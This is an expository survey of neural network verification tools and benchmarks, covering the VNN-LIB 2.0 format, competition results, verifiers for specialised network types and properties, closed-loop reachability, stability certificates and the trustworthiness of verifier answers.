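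Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. In this version, a file begins with its version number, then declares its networks and lists its conditions. For the small network from the first section, the property y ≤ 2.5 looks like this after the version line:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
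(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The declaration gives the network two inputs and one output, all 32-bit floating-point numbers. The last line requires y to be above 2.5 because the file describes a counterexample. A file can also declare several networks, or apply one network to two different inputs. Its conditions can relate all of their inputs and outputs, and it can refer to values in hidden layers.

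Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements. The new grammar explicitly allows multiplication, so a condition can contain a product of two variables. But Roy and colleagues say the arithmetic operations are the same as in version 1.0, so the gain may be mainly that every tool now has the same definition to follow. The grammar has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its workaround.

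The meaning of a VNN-LIB file also depends on the network file, and the ONNX format has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues handle this by listing what any network format must define, such as its number types and the function each network computes. The standard can then stay the same when ONNX changes. They also formalised the standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs. This makes it precise, but a verifier can still implement it incorrectly.

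Adoption has been quick. In 2026, all 24 regular benchmarks came in both the old and new formats, and four of the six extended benchmarks came only in the new one. Tools could read most of the new files and used the old versions when a new file contained something they didn't support. Free parsers probably helped. Daggitt reports that they run 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

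### Are the tools still diverse?

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best-performing tools all combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. This approach may be better than the others in general, or the overall ranking may obscure tools that are better on particular problems.

König (2025) investigated the second possibility in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, using 79 image classifiers, 41 for MNIST digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The main experiment checked local robustness on 100 images per network, at a perturbation radius of 0.012. It compared eight complete verifiers, five running on a CPU and three on a GPU, allowing each up to an hour per instance. All used their default settings, as an ordinary user might.

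König measured each verifier's contribution with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Imagine adding the verifiers to a team one at a time and counting how many new instances each one solves. The Shapley value is the average of this count over all possible orders:

φ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of the instances that v adds to those already solved

Suppose verifier A solves 90 instances and verifier B solves 60, with 50 solved by both. A adds 90 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 65. B adds 60 or 10, so its value is 35. This is equivalent to splitting the credit for each instance equally among the verifiers that solve it.

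The table shows how three verifiers that run on graphics chips performed on ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances per dataset. The "only" columns count instances that one verifier solved and the other two did not. MN-BaB combines linear bounds with the multi-neuron relaxations of the older tool ERAN, and BaDNB developed from the early branch-and-bound verifier BaB.

| Verifier | MNIST solved | Shapley share | Only | CIFAR-10 solved | Shapley share | Only |
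|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 42% | 0 | 1,828 | 29% | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 39% | 18 | 1,639 | 26% | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 19% | 8 | 2,332 | 45% | 250 |
| Any of the three | 2,308 | – | – | 2,364 | – | – |

König concludes that the verifiers strongly complement one another. The Shapley values alone are weak evidence for this, because two identical verifiers would also share the credit equally. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN has the largest share of the credit even though it solved no problem that both of the others missed.

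Using α,β-CROWN on both datasets would solve 4,075 instances. Switching to BaDNB for CIFAR-10 would raise this by 12%, to 4,579, while running all three tools on every instance would add only another 2%. Choosing the right tool for each dataset therefore helped much more than combining tools.

Software problems also explain part of the difference. BaDNB failed on many MNIST instances because it did not support the network or hit an unspecified error, and the other two returned errors on many CIFAR-10 networks. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances solved, 2,262 were solved by finding a counterexample, so the result is weak evidence of which verifier is best at proofs. Some of the clearest differences were on networks with other activation functions. VeriNet, which runs on a CPU, solved 556 of 600 MNIST instances with the tanh function, while α,β-CROWN solved 319.

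König also reanalysed the 2022 competition, where developers could adjust their tools to the benchmarks. The other GPU-based tools solved almost no instances that α,β-CROWN didn't. But Marabou, which ran on a CPU, solved 36 instances on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool did.

The 2026 results look more like that competition than like König's main experiment. α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or jointly, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It left 209 of the 3,373 instances unsolved, 77 of them in the benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Even if other tools solved all of the remaining 132, adding them to α,β-CROWN would increase the number of instances solved on the other 23 benchmarks by only about 4%.

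The vision transformer benchmark could be a large exception. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed the instances where their attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its vision transformer result may be a real advance, but it needs checking before it counts as strong evidence that the tools complement one another.

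The tools ranked below the top two vary more. PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved almost the same number of instances overall but did well on different ones. On networks used in computer systems, PyRAT solved 163 of 194 instances and NeuralSAT solved 121. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT solved 136 of 200 and PyRAT solved 110.

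## Which tools specialise in particular kinds of network?

Few tools in the 2026 competition specialise in one kind of network. Most are built to cover as many kinds as possible, and they differ in how tightly they can bound each one. To prove a property, a verifier needs a sound bounding rule for every operation in the network. Without one, it can still attack the network but can't bound its output. A sound but very loose rule is little better, because the resulting bounds may be too wide to prove the property.

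Some networks are easier to verify than ReLU networks in general, because their structure allows a faster algorithm. Two-level lattice networks, described below, are the clearest example.

### Smooth and trigonometric functions

A verifier can represent a ReLU exactly after splitting it once, because each piece is a straight line. Many networks instead use curved functions, such as the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), tanh (a similar curve from −1 to 1) or sine, which is useful in networks that represent images and 3D scenes. These stay curved however often a verifier splits them.

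Splitting still helps. Between 0 and π, for example, the sine lies between flat lines at 0 and 1, which enclose an area of 3.14. If the verifier splits at π/2 and fits new lines on each side, the total area drops to 0.65. More splits shrink it further but never to zero.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for splitting on any such function, called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. A ReLU has only one sensible split point, but a curved function has many, so GenBaB prepares a lookup table before verification starts. For each pair of limits l and u on a grid, the table gives the split point that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines. Building the table takes about two minutes for a sine network, and the same table works for every image.

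GenBaB also has a new rule for choosing which neuron to split. For each candidate, it recomputes the linear bound from the split function back to the neuron, then uses linear bounds stored at the start to extend it directly to the network's inputs. The older rule, BaBSR, stops early and discards the remaining terms.

The table shows how many of 100 CIFAR-10 images each version proved robust at ε = 1/255. Shi and colleagues had removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images for which an attack succeeded. "4×100" means four layers of 100 neurons, and GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU.

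| Version | Sigmoid 4×100 | Sine 4×100 | Sine 4×500 | GeLU 4×100 | GeLU 4×500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 28 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 27 |
| Splitting in the middle, BaBSR-style rule | 34 | 9 | 7 | 64 | 39 |
| Splitting in the middle, new rule | 57 | 56 | 21 | 74 | 36 |
| Lookup table and new rule (GenBaB) | 58 | 60 | 22 | 82 | 39 |

On the sine networks, almost all of the gain came from choosing better neurons. The lookup table mattered more for the smaller GeLU network, while on the larger GeLU network GenBaB did no better than the simplest kind of splitting.

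A more practical test is ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark. Its networks take the demand for electricity and predict how to run the power plants. Extra layers then use sines, cosines, sigmoids and squares to calculate how far this plan would violate the grid's physical limits, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line. The property to verify is that each violation stays below a threshold.

On the original 23 instances, an attack found one counterexample and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 16. Splitting only the ReLUs, chosen with the new rule, was enough to prove 21, so splitting curved functions as well added only one proof.

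According to Brix and colleagues, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results on this benchmark in 2023. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. SuperSimple, which uses α,β-CROWN's bounding library but never splits, solved 17. This suggests that the right bounding rules aren't enough on these networks, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics chip, which may have lowered its score.

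### Binarised and quantised networks

In a binarised network, the weights, the neurons' outputs or both can only be −1 or 1, which saves memory and energy on small devices. The activation function is the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

Linear bounds are loose at this jump. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, any line above the function must be at least 1 at zero and any line below it must be at most −1, so the gap there is at least 2, however narrow the range of inputs. For a ReLU with an input between −0.01 and 0.01, the gap at zero is only 0.005. Splitting the sign function at zero makes the bounds exact, but a large network may need very many splits.

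Verifiers can also use logic solvers for binarised neurons, whose inputs and weights are all −1 or 1. If such a neuron has five inputs, its weighted sum is positive exactly when at least three inputs match their weights. A verifier can write this counting condition as a logic formula without approximation. The formula covers only the fully binarised parts of a network, and its size grows with the network.

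The competition's benchmark for binarised networks uses three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, two of which also contain some real-valued parameters. Its 45 instances combine three images per network with five perturbation radii. In 2026, no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because few of the properties can be true. The 36 counterexamples leave at most nine that could be true, and the 43 that Kaulen and colleagues recorded in 2025 leave at most two. A benchmark with smaller perturbations would better test whether verifiers can prove anything about these networks.

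Quantisation, which is milder than binarisation, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, often 256 (8 bits). The network that runs on a device therefore differs slightly from the one its developers trained, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to the rounded version.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to account for rounded weights. The latest version of the verifier NNV includes a method called ModelStar, which allows each weight to lie anywhere within a small interval around its original value. With 8 bits, neighbouring values are 1/255 of the weight range apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most half of that, or about 0.2% of the range.

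When the input is a single image and only one layer is rounded, that layer's inputs are known numbers, so its outputs are linear in the unknown rounding errors and a star set represents them exactly. If the next layer is rounded too, its unknown weights multiply unknown inputs, and the verifier has to approximate.

Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. With errors of up to 0.2% in one layer, it proved that 69 of 100 images kept the correct classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method based on intervals. This result doesn't yet verify a real 8-bit network, which would normally round every layer. Such a network may also use fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, and ModelStar doesn't model that intermediate rounding.

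### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as sensor readings, one step at a time, combining each new input with a state carried over from the previous step. A verifier can unroll the network into an ordinary one with a copy of the layers for each step, but errors in the bounds then build up over the sequence.

The most common type, the LSTM, also multiplies values together. One factor is usually a sigmoid "gate" g between 0 and 1, which controls how much of another value v to let through. If v lies between −1 and 1, then

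−g ≤ gv ≤ g

This bound is sound but loose because it ignores the sign of v. If the verifier splits at v = 0, the bounds become 0 ≤ gv ≤ g for v ≥ 0 and −g ≤ gv ≤ 0 for v ≤ 0, which halves the gap.

PROVER is a verifier for recurrent networks. Shi and colleagues compared it with GenBaB on the hardest LSTM from PROVER's main experiments, which reads each MNIST image as seven slices. PROVER proved robustness for 63 of 100 images and GenBaB for 84. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 98. α,β-CROWN reached 82 without splitting, so nearly all of GenBaB's lead over PROVER came from better bounds.

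Some recurrent networks remain difficult for both GenBaB and PROVER. On an LSTM with 64 hidden neurons that classifies CIFAR-10 images, GenBaB verified 14 of 100 images and PROVER verified 3.

NNV and PyRAT also support recurrent networks. NNV3 adds the ability to verify properties that must hold for sequences of different lengths, up to a fixed limit.

### Graph networks and neural differential equations

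A graph network works on objects (nodes) and the connections between them, such as the substations and transmission lines of a power grid. In each layer, every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours, so uncertainty about one node spreads one connection further with each layer. The connections can also have uncertain values.

If a graph network's graph is fixed, adding up the values of a node's neighbours and multiplying them by weights is linear. NNV3's GraphStar uses this to pass a star set through that part of a layer exactly, so only the activation functions need approximation. CORA handles some graph networks with a set representation related to zonotopes, and other researchers have rewritten graph networks as ordinary ones so that Marabou can verify them.

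Tumlin and colleagues tried GraphStar on a standard model grid with 24 connection points, whereas real grids can have thousands. For three kinds of graph network, with ten instances each, they checked whether predicted voltages stay within safe limits when the power values at each point change by 0.00001 to 0.01. They describe this as a demonstration that the method works, not a test of how far it scales.

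A neural differential equation computes how fast a state is changing instead of applying a fixed sequence of layers, and its output is the state after a set time. A verifier has to enclose every path the state could take. It usually works in short time steps, and any looseness in the enclosure at one step carries over to the next.

The verifier's error depends heavily on the shape it uses to enclose the possible states. Suppose the equation rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees per step. After eight steps, the square is back where it started. But a verifier that encloses the result in an upright box at every step makes the box √2 times wider each time, so the final box is 16 times too wide. Zonotopes and star sets can rotate with the states and add no error. Tools with roots in control theory suit the problem because they use such shapes, although networks add curved motion, which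 needs further approximation.

NNV has supported neural differential equations since version 2.0. Tumlin and colleagues compare 16 tools and list only one other that does. They report no new results on these networks.

### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network has ReLUs, but they are arranged so that the output has a simple form. The network computes a number of linear functions ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … and sorts them into groups, which can overlap. It takes the smallest value in each group, then the largest of those results:

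f(x) = max over all groups of (the smallest ℓᵢ(x) in the group)

Every function that a ReLU network can compute also has a lattice form, so this is less restrictive than it sounds. The small network from the earlier sections, for example, computes the largest of 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each group contains a single function. To prove y ≤ 2.5, a verifier only has to maximise each of the four functions over the input box. The maxima are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the bound holds.

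With larger groups, f(x) exceeds a limit b only if every function in some group exceeds b at the same input. For each group, these conditions are linear inequalities, so the verifier needs only one linear program per group and no splitting.

Lower limits take more work. For f(x) to fall below a, every group must contain at least one function that is below a. With two inputs, each linear function equals a along a straight line, and 64 lines cut the plane into at most 2,081 pieces. Within a piece, the same functions are below a everywhere, so each piece needs only one check. But with ten inputs, the maximum is more than 150 billion pieces.

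Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, built a verifier around this structure. It was 400 to 1,900 times faster than leading general verifiers on the same lattice networks. It accepts only lattice networks, and it can check only whether each output stays within a fixed range. They did not study converting ordinary networks to lattice form, which could make the networks much larger.

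Their group also proposed the competition's lattice benchmark, which has 32 two-input networks. In 2023, FastBATLLNN solved all 32 instances, but so did NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues reported that four general verifiers solved all 32: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. SobolBox, the sampling tool, also scored 32, although its "proved" answers are not proofs. CORA and Bright each missed one.

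General verifiers probably benefit from having only two inputs to split. The competition also gives no credit for speed, so these results don't show that general tools have become as fast as FastBATLLNN. Speed matters because Ferlez and colleagues wanted to use it to check controllers in a loop with the system they control, which can require many verification runs for one property.

### NNV3 and the cost of breadth

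Unlike FastBATLLNN, NNV3, released in September 2026, covers many kinds of network. All of its set types are star sets, and they differ in whether a point represents a list of numbers, an image, a video or the values on a graph. To support a new kind of data, developers define the points and write rules for the new layers, then reuse the rest of the code.

Using the set type for video, Tumlin and colleagues proved a classifier robust on seven of ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits at each of three perturbation radii, up to 3/255. Each video took about 37 seconds on average. More frames or larger images need more memory and time, so the method is still far from handling ordinary video.

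NNV3 has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for its star sets. It samples inputs, trains a simpler model to imitate the network and measures how far the two differ. On a small object detector, this took about two minutes and 9,230 samples per property. It produced a set that should, with 99.9% confidence, contain the network's output for at least 99.9% of random inputs. This doesn't prove the property, because an attacker could choose one of the rare inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover.

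NNV3 accepts many kinds of network but isn't strong on all of them. On 30 image-classification instances from an earlier competition, it found ten counterexamples using approximate star sets but proved nothing. In the 2026 competition, NNV solved 19 of the 69 power-grid instances and 20 of the 32 lattice instances. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that specialised tools may do better on particular benchmarks. NNV3 doesn't support attention, the central operation in transformers.

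### Do specialists keep their lead?

General verifiers have caught up with specialised ones on networks whose operations linear bounds handle well. α,β-CROWN overtook PROVER on recurrent networks and matched FastBATLLNN's score on lattice networks. When its developers add an operation to their library, slope optimisation and branch and bound work on it too, whereas developers of a specialised tool have to build and maintain such methods for far fewer users.

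Much of this evidence comes from the α,β-CROWN team's own experiments, but in one independent comparison, by König, VeriNet solved far more MNIST instances with tanh than α,β-CROWN did. On three other tanh networks, Shi and colleagues found that GenBaB verified between 59 and 78 of 100 images and VeriNet between 16 and 31. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the networks were different and König also counted counterexamples. But they show that the best tool for a type of activation function can change with the test.

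Nobody has run a comparable contest for graph networks or neural differential equations. None of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 includes either kind, or a recurrent network. The tools from control theory have the widest support for them, but that could be due to a lack of competition as much as a better method.

Specialised structure could remain useful even if specialised tools disappear, because an engineer who is free to choose the network can pick one that is easy to verify. Ferlez and colleagues suggest designing controllers as lattice networks from the start. This avoids the conversion problem and still allows the faster algorithm to be used, provided the controller has only a few inputs.

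## Which tools specialise in particular kinds of property?

Local robustness concerns a single pass through one network, for inputs within a small box. Many safety properties don't fit this pattern. A network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly, a stability proof has to cover a large region of states, and monotonicity compares two runs. Control over many time steps has its own tools and yearly comparison. For most other properties, the leading general verifiers also perform best, usually because researchers have found a way to restate the property in terms of a single pass.

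### Networks that steer a physical system

In a closed-loop system, a network receives the state of a physical system, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and outputs an action. The action changes the state, and the network receives the new state a fraction of a second later. A safety property requires that the state never enter an unsafe set, while a reach property requires that it arrive in a goal set by a deadline. Checking the network alone can't establish either property, because both also depend on how the physical system responds to the network's actions.

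Most tools use reachability analysis:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Bound the actions the network could choose for states in that set.
3. Enclose every state the system could reach before the network acts again.
4. Repeat from the new enclosure until the time limit, comparing each enclosure with the unsafe set or the goal.

As with neural differential equations, looseness in the bounds carries over from each step to the next. Suppose the state is a number x between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller adds −x/2 to it. The next state is x/2, so after ten steps the state is within 0.001 of zero. A tool that bounds the controller's output separately from the state computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for the output, and therefore −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, its range for the state is about −58 to 58.

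The remedy is to track how each action depends on the state. A Taylor model does this by writing the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval for the error. A polynomial zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope by allowing products of its variables, so it can have curved edges.

Researchers compare such tools in one category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly event that deliberately doesn't rank them. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) covers 12 benchmarks and five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach and NNV. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) again lists five tools, with immrax in place of GoTube. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four because NNV did not take part, although three of NNV's developers co-wrote the report.

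The 12 benchmarks of 2026 contain 23 instances, counting each variant separately. The table covers the three tools that analysed them as specified. "Open" includes instances that a tool did not attempt.

| Tool | Physics | Controller | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | Linear bounds | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | 13 | 7 | 3 |
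| JuliaReach | Taylor models | Zonotopes | 11 | 4 | 8 |

CROWN-Reach comes from the α,β-CROWN team and uses the same bounding library. It has a narrow lead over CORA, but each does better on some problems. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a drone with 12 state variables reaches its target height, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. On one of the double-pendulum controllers, CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds and CORA found none.

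Every tool failed on the same two benchmarks. In one, a controller must balance a pole on a cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only when each range of initial values was cut to 40% of its width. The other benchmark limits a docking spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the curved shape of this limit. But CORA's enclosure of the possible states also grew very rapidly over the 40 seconds, so a better way to check the limit would not be enough for that tool.

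How a controller was trained can matter as much as the tool. One benchmark has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds on the one trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds on the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The result can also depend on what people outside the system do. In one benchmark, an aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and nine networks advise the pilot. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot can follow most advisories with any of several accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the aircraft safe for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but not for 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, only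 19.5 is safe. These results cover two fixed rules for the pilot's choices, whereas the original property allows any sequence of choices.

Progress has slowed. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported better results and speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026, the four returning tools settled essentially the same instances as the year before. The main change was that JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

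### Branch and bound for feedback systems

CLIPPER, introduced in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026), instead unrolls the whole system into one large computation, with a copy of the controller and the physics for every time step. It encloses each nonlinear part of the physics between two flat surfaces whose slopes it can adjust, much as α-CROWN does for a ReLU. It can then propagate linear bounds backwards from the last step to the initial state. In the one-number example above, these bounds are exact at every step because everything in the example is linear.

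If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron or divide the range of a state variable at any time step. Earlier branch-and-bound methods could only divide the initial states. In a test on two systems with 96 pieces each, allowing splits at later steps made the volume of the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15% to 25% longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances adapted from the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks. CLIPPER handled ten, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and two solvers based on mixed-integer programs four each. CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than the mixed-integer solvers on the instances they could handle.

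CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller than the totals make it look, because four of the properties are false and a tool received credit for these just for computing an enclosure. Of the eight true properties, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CORA was also 3 to 14 times faster on three of the five that both proved. In those three problems the set of possible states rotates, and the upright box that CLIPPER uses to store the states at each step fits a rotating set badly.

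The test also replaced continuous motion with one jump per time step, which changed some of the answers. The single pendulum and two controllers for a spring-mounted cart violate their properties in this version, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved those properties for continuous motion. CROWN-Reach, which was built for continuous motion, failed in this test on an adaptive cruise control problem that it solved in 2.9 seconds at ARCH-COMP. The experiment is therefore good evidence that branch and bound works for feedback systems, but weak evidence about which tool is best for real vehicles.

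immrax shows how sensitive the results are to such modelling choices. It assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and under that assumption the single pendulum misses its goal.

### Certificates of stability and safety

Reachability analysis covers a limited time, such as the five seconds after the car ahead brakes. A Lyapunov function can provide a guarantee with no time limit. It is a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If x⁺ is the state one step after x, the main condition is

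V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x with V(x) < c, except the target itself

A system that starts in the region V < c can then never leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. If the region is bounded and both V and the system's motion are continuous, the state also converges to the target.

In the one-number example, x⁺ = x/2, and V(x) = |x| works because V halves at every step. This V is also a small ReLU network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A verifier can therefore join the controller, the physics and two copies of V into one network that computes V(x) − V(x⁺), and prove that the output is positive. The proof covers a single step, so errors can't build up over time.

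This turns a control problem into an ordinary verification problem, but not an easy one. The competition benchmark lsnc_relu concerns a controller for a drone moving in two dimensions. Each instance covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The network is one of the smallest in the competition, with 275 parameters and six inputs according to Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT eight, and no other tool scored.

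The instances are probably hard because each covers a wide region in which V may fall only slightly, so a verifier has to divide the region many times, and the time limits average just 27 seconds. Size clearly isn't the obstacle. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, but Vibecheck, from other developers, got the same score as the team's tool. The benchmark represents the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate it, so the proofs apply only to the imitation, whichever verifier produces them.

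A safety certificate is similar, but doesn't require the system to settle at a target. It is a network that marks certain states as safe, and a verifier has to prove two things about every marked state:

- The state satisfies the safety constraint, such as staying clear of an obstacle.
- The next state is also marked.

Together, these imply that a system starting in a marked state stays safe forever. The benchmark cersyve contains 12 such problems, with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six, while PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. Several tools can therefore check certificates like these, whereas stability on lsnc_relu is a speciality of two.

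Certificates move much of the difficulty from the verifier to whoever trains V or the safety network. A counterexample shows that the certificate is wrong, but the controller may still be safe, and a different certificate might prove that it is.

### Properties that compare two runs

Relational properties concern two or more runs, on different inputs or through different networks:

- Monotonicity requires an output to move in the right direction when an input rises. For example, some databases use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a broader query shouldn't get a lower estimate.
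- Equivalence requires two networks to agree on every input, such as an original and a smaller version with some of its weights removed.
- Global robustness requires a network to treat all similar inputs alike, not just those near one chosen input.

Global robustness is hard even to define. The obvious definition requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. No useful classifier can satisfy this, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close.

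Athavale and colleagues avoid the problem by using the network's confidence, the share between 0 and 1 that it assigns to its chosen class. Their earlier definition requires that if the network classifies x with confidence above τ, every input within ε of x gets the same class. Their new definition requires this only of nearby inputs that the network also classifies with confidence above τ.

For example, suppose a classifier with one input x gives class A the score x and class B the score 0. With the usual formula for confidence, it is more than 75% confident when x is above 1.10 or below −1.10. If τ is 75% and ε is 1.5, the earlier definition fails because the input 1.1 is confidently in class A, while −0.4, which is within ε of it, is in class B with 60% confidence. The new definition holds because confident inputs from different classes are at least 2.2 apart. This weaker guarantee is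 useful if the surrounding system rejects low-confidence answers or passes them to a person. Otherwise, the −0.4 case is still a problem.

An ordinary verifier can check two runs by joining two copies of the network, but it then approximates each copy independently. In the small network from the first section, the zonotope method writes the output as e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, where e₃ and e₄ represent approximation errors at the two ReLUs. A second copy with the same input has its own errors, e₅ and e₆. Subtracting one output from the other gives a range of −2 to 2, although the true difference is always 0.

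A differential zonotope adds a third zonotope that encloses the difference between the runs. In this example, the difference starts at 0 and stays at 0 through every layer, so the proof is immediate. More generally, two outputs of a ReLU never differ by more than the corresponding inputs. An earlier tool, VeryDiff, used differential zonotopes to compare two networks on the same input.

For global robustness the inputs differ too, and the encoding has to allow for every permitted pair. Athavale and colleagues give the two inputs one shared variable and one private variable each. For inputs between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1:

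x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

The shared part cancels in x − y, so the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With fully separate variables, the computed difference would range from −1 to 1.

TwoSafe verifies a property that compares two runs of a network over the whole input space. It can handle networks with up to 561 inputs and either a layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50. The best earlier method for this property reached 15 ReLUs. Tools for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons, but they check one run in a small box of inputs, which is much easier.

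General verifiers have begun to handle relational properties too, helped by the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format. The 2026 competition had two relational benchmarks based on the ACAS Xu networks, with 50 instances each. The organisers had not received descriptions of these benchmarks when they wrote their report, but from their names, one appears to compare networks with the same layout and the other to check monotonicity.

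| Tool | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Monotonic: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

No other tool scored on either benchmark, but this overstates how specialised the skill is, because both benchmarks were in the extended track, which several teams skipped, and came only in the new format. The monotonicity results also don't show whether any tool can prove monotonicity, since all 50 properties are false. The isomorphic benchmark is the better test, and the gap between 28 and 46 proofs there reflects a real difference. PyRAT's developers credit their result to zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks.

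### Guarantees for most inputs

NNV's probabilistic mode, described in the previous section, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction, and n2v has a similar option. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the input set X, such as the uniform one, and make a rough prediction of the network's output for any input.
2. Draw m new random inputs from the distribution and measure how far each real output is from its prediction.
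3. Widen the prediction by the largest of these errors to get a set R of likely outputs.
4. Check that every output in R is allowed.

The guarantee has two levels of probability. Let p be the share of inputs that the guarantee should cover. The set R covers less than p only if all m samples happened to miss the inputs with the largest errors, and the chance of that is at most pᵐ. Therefore:

With probability at least 1 − pᵐ over the choice of samples, a new input drawn from the same distribution produces an output in R with probability at least p.

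For 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, pᵐ must be at most 0.001, which takes 6,905 samples. Using the second-largest error instead, so that one extreme sample can't make R too wide, raises this to 9,230, the number of samples used per property in the NNV3 object-detector test described earlier. The method scales well because neither number depends on how many neurons or inputs the network has. However, a large network can still make the prediction in step 1 poor, and R would then be too wide to be useful.

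If R contains only allowed outputs, the property holds for at least 99.9% of random inputs, with 99.9% confidence. It may still be false.

In a box with 3,072 inputs, the images with every value in the upper half of its range make up only one part in 2³⁰⁷² of the volume, so a network could misclassify all of them without affecting the guarantee from conformal prediction. The method therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided that the samples follow the same distribution as the noise.

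The competition's result tables don't list probabilistic answers separately, so they don't show whether NNV and n2v relied on this method for any of the properties they reported as proved, or for how many.

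## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A tool can report a false property as proved even when its method is sound in theory. Its code may contain a bug. The network may run on rounded numbers while the proof assumes exact ones. The network in the file given to the tool may also differ from the software that people use.

### Bugs, rounding and mismatched software

A small bug can produce a false proof. In the network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs are between −1 and 1, and the correct upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1, where z is the ReLU's input. If a programmer forgets the constant 1, the verifier computes y ≤ x₁, which is at most 1, and reports y ≤ 1.5 as proved. But the input (1, 0) gives y = 2.

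Developers can catch some of these bugs by comparing the bounds with real runs of the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 entrant ACT does this automatically. In the example, one run at (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because the output is 2 and the computed upper bound is 1. The comparison covers only the sampled inputs, so it can miss a bug that affects other inputs.

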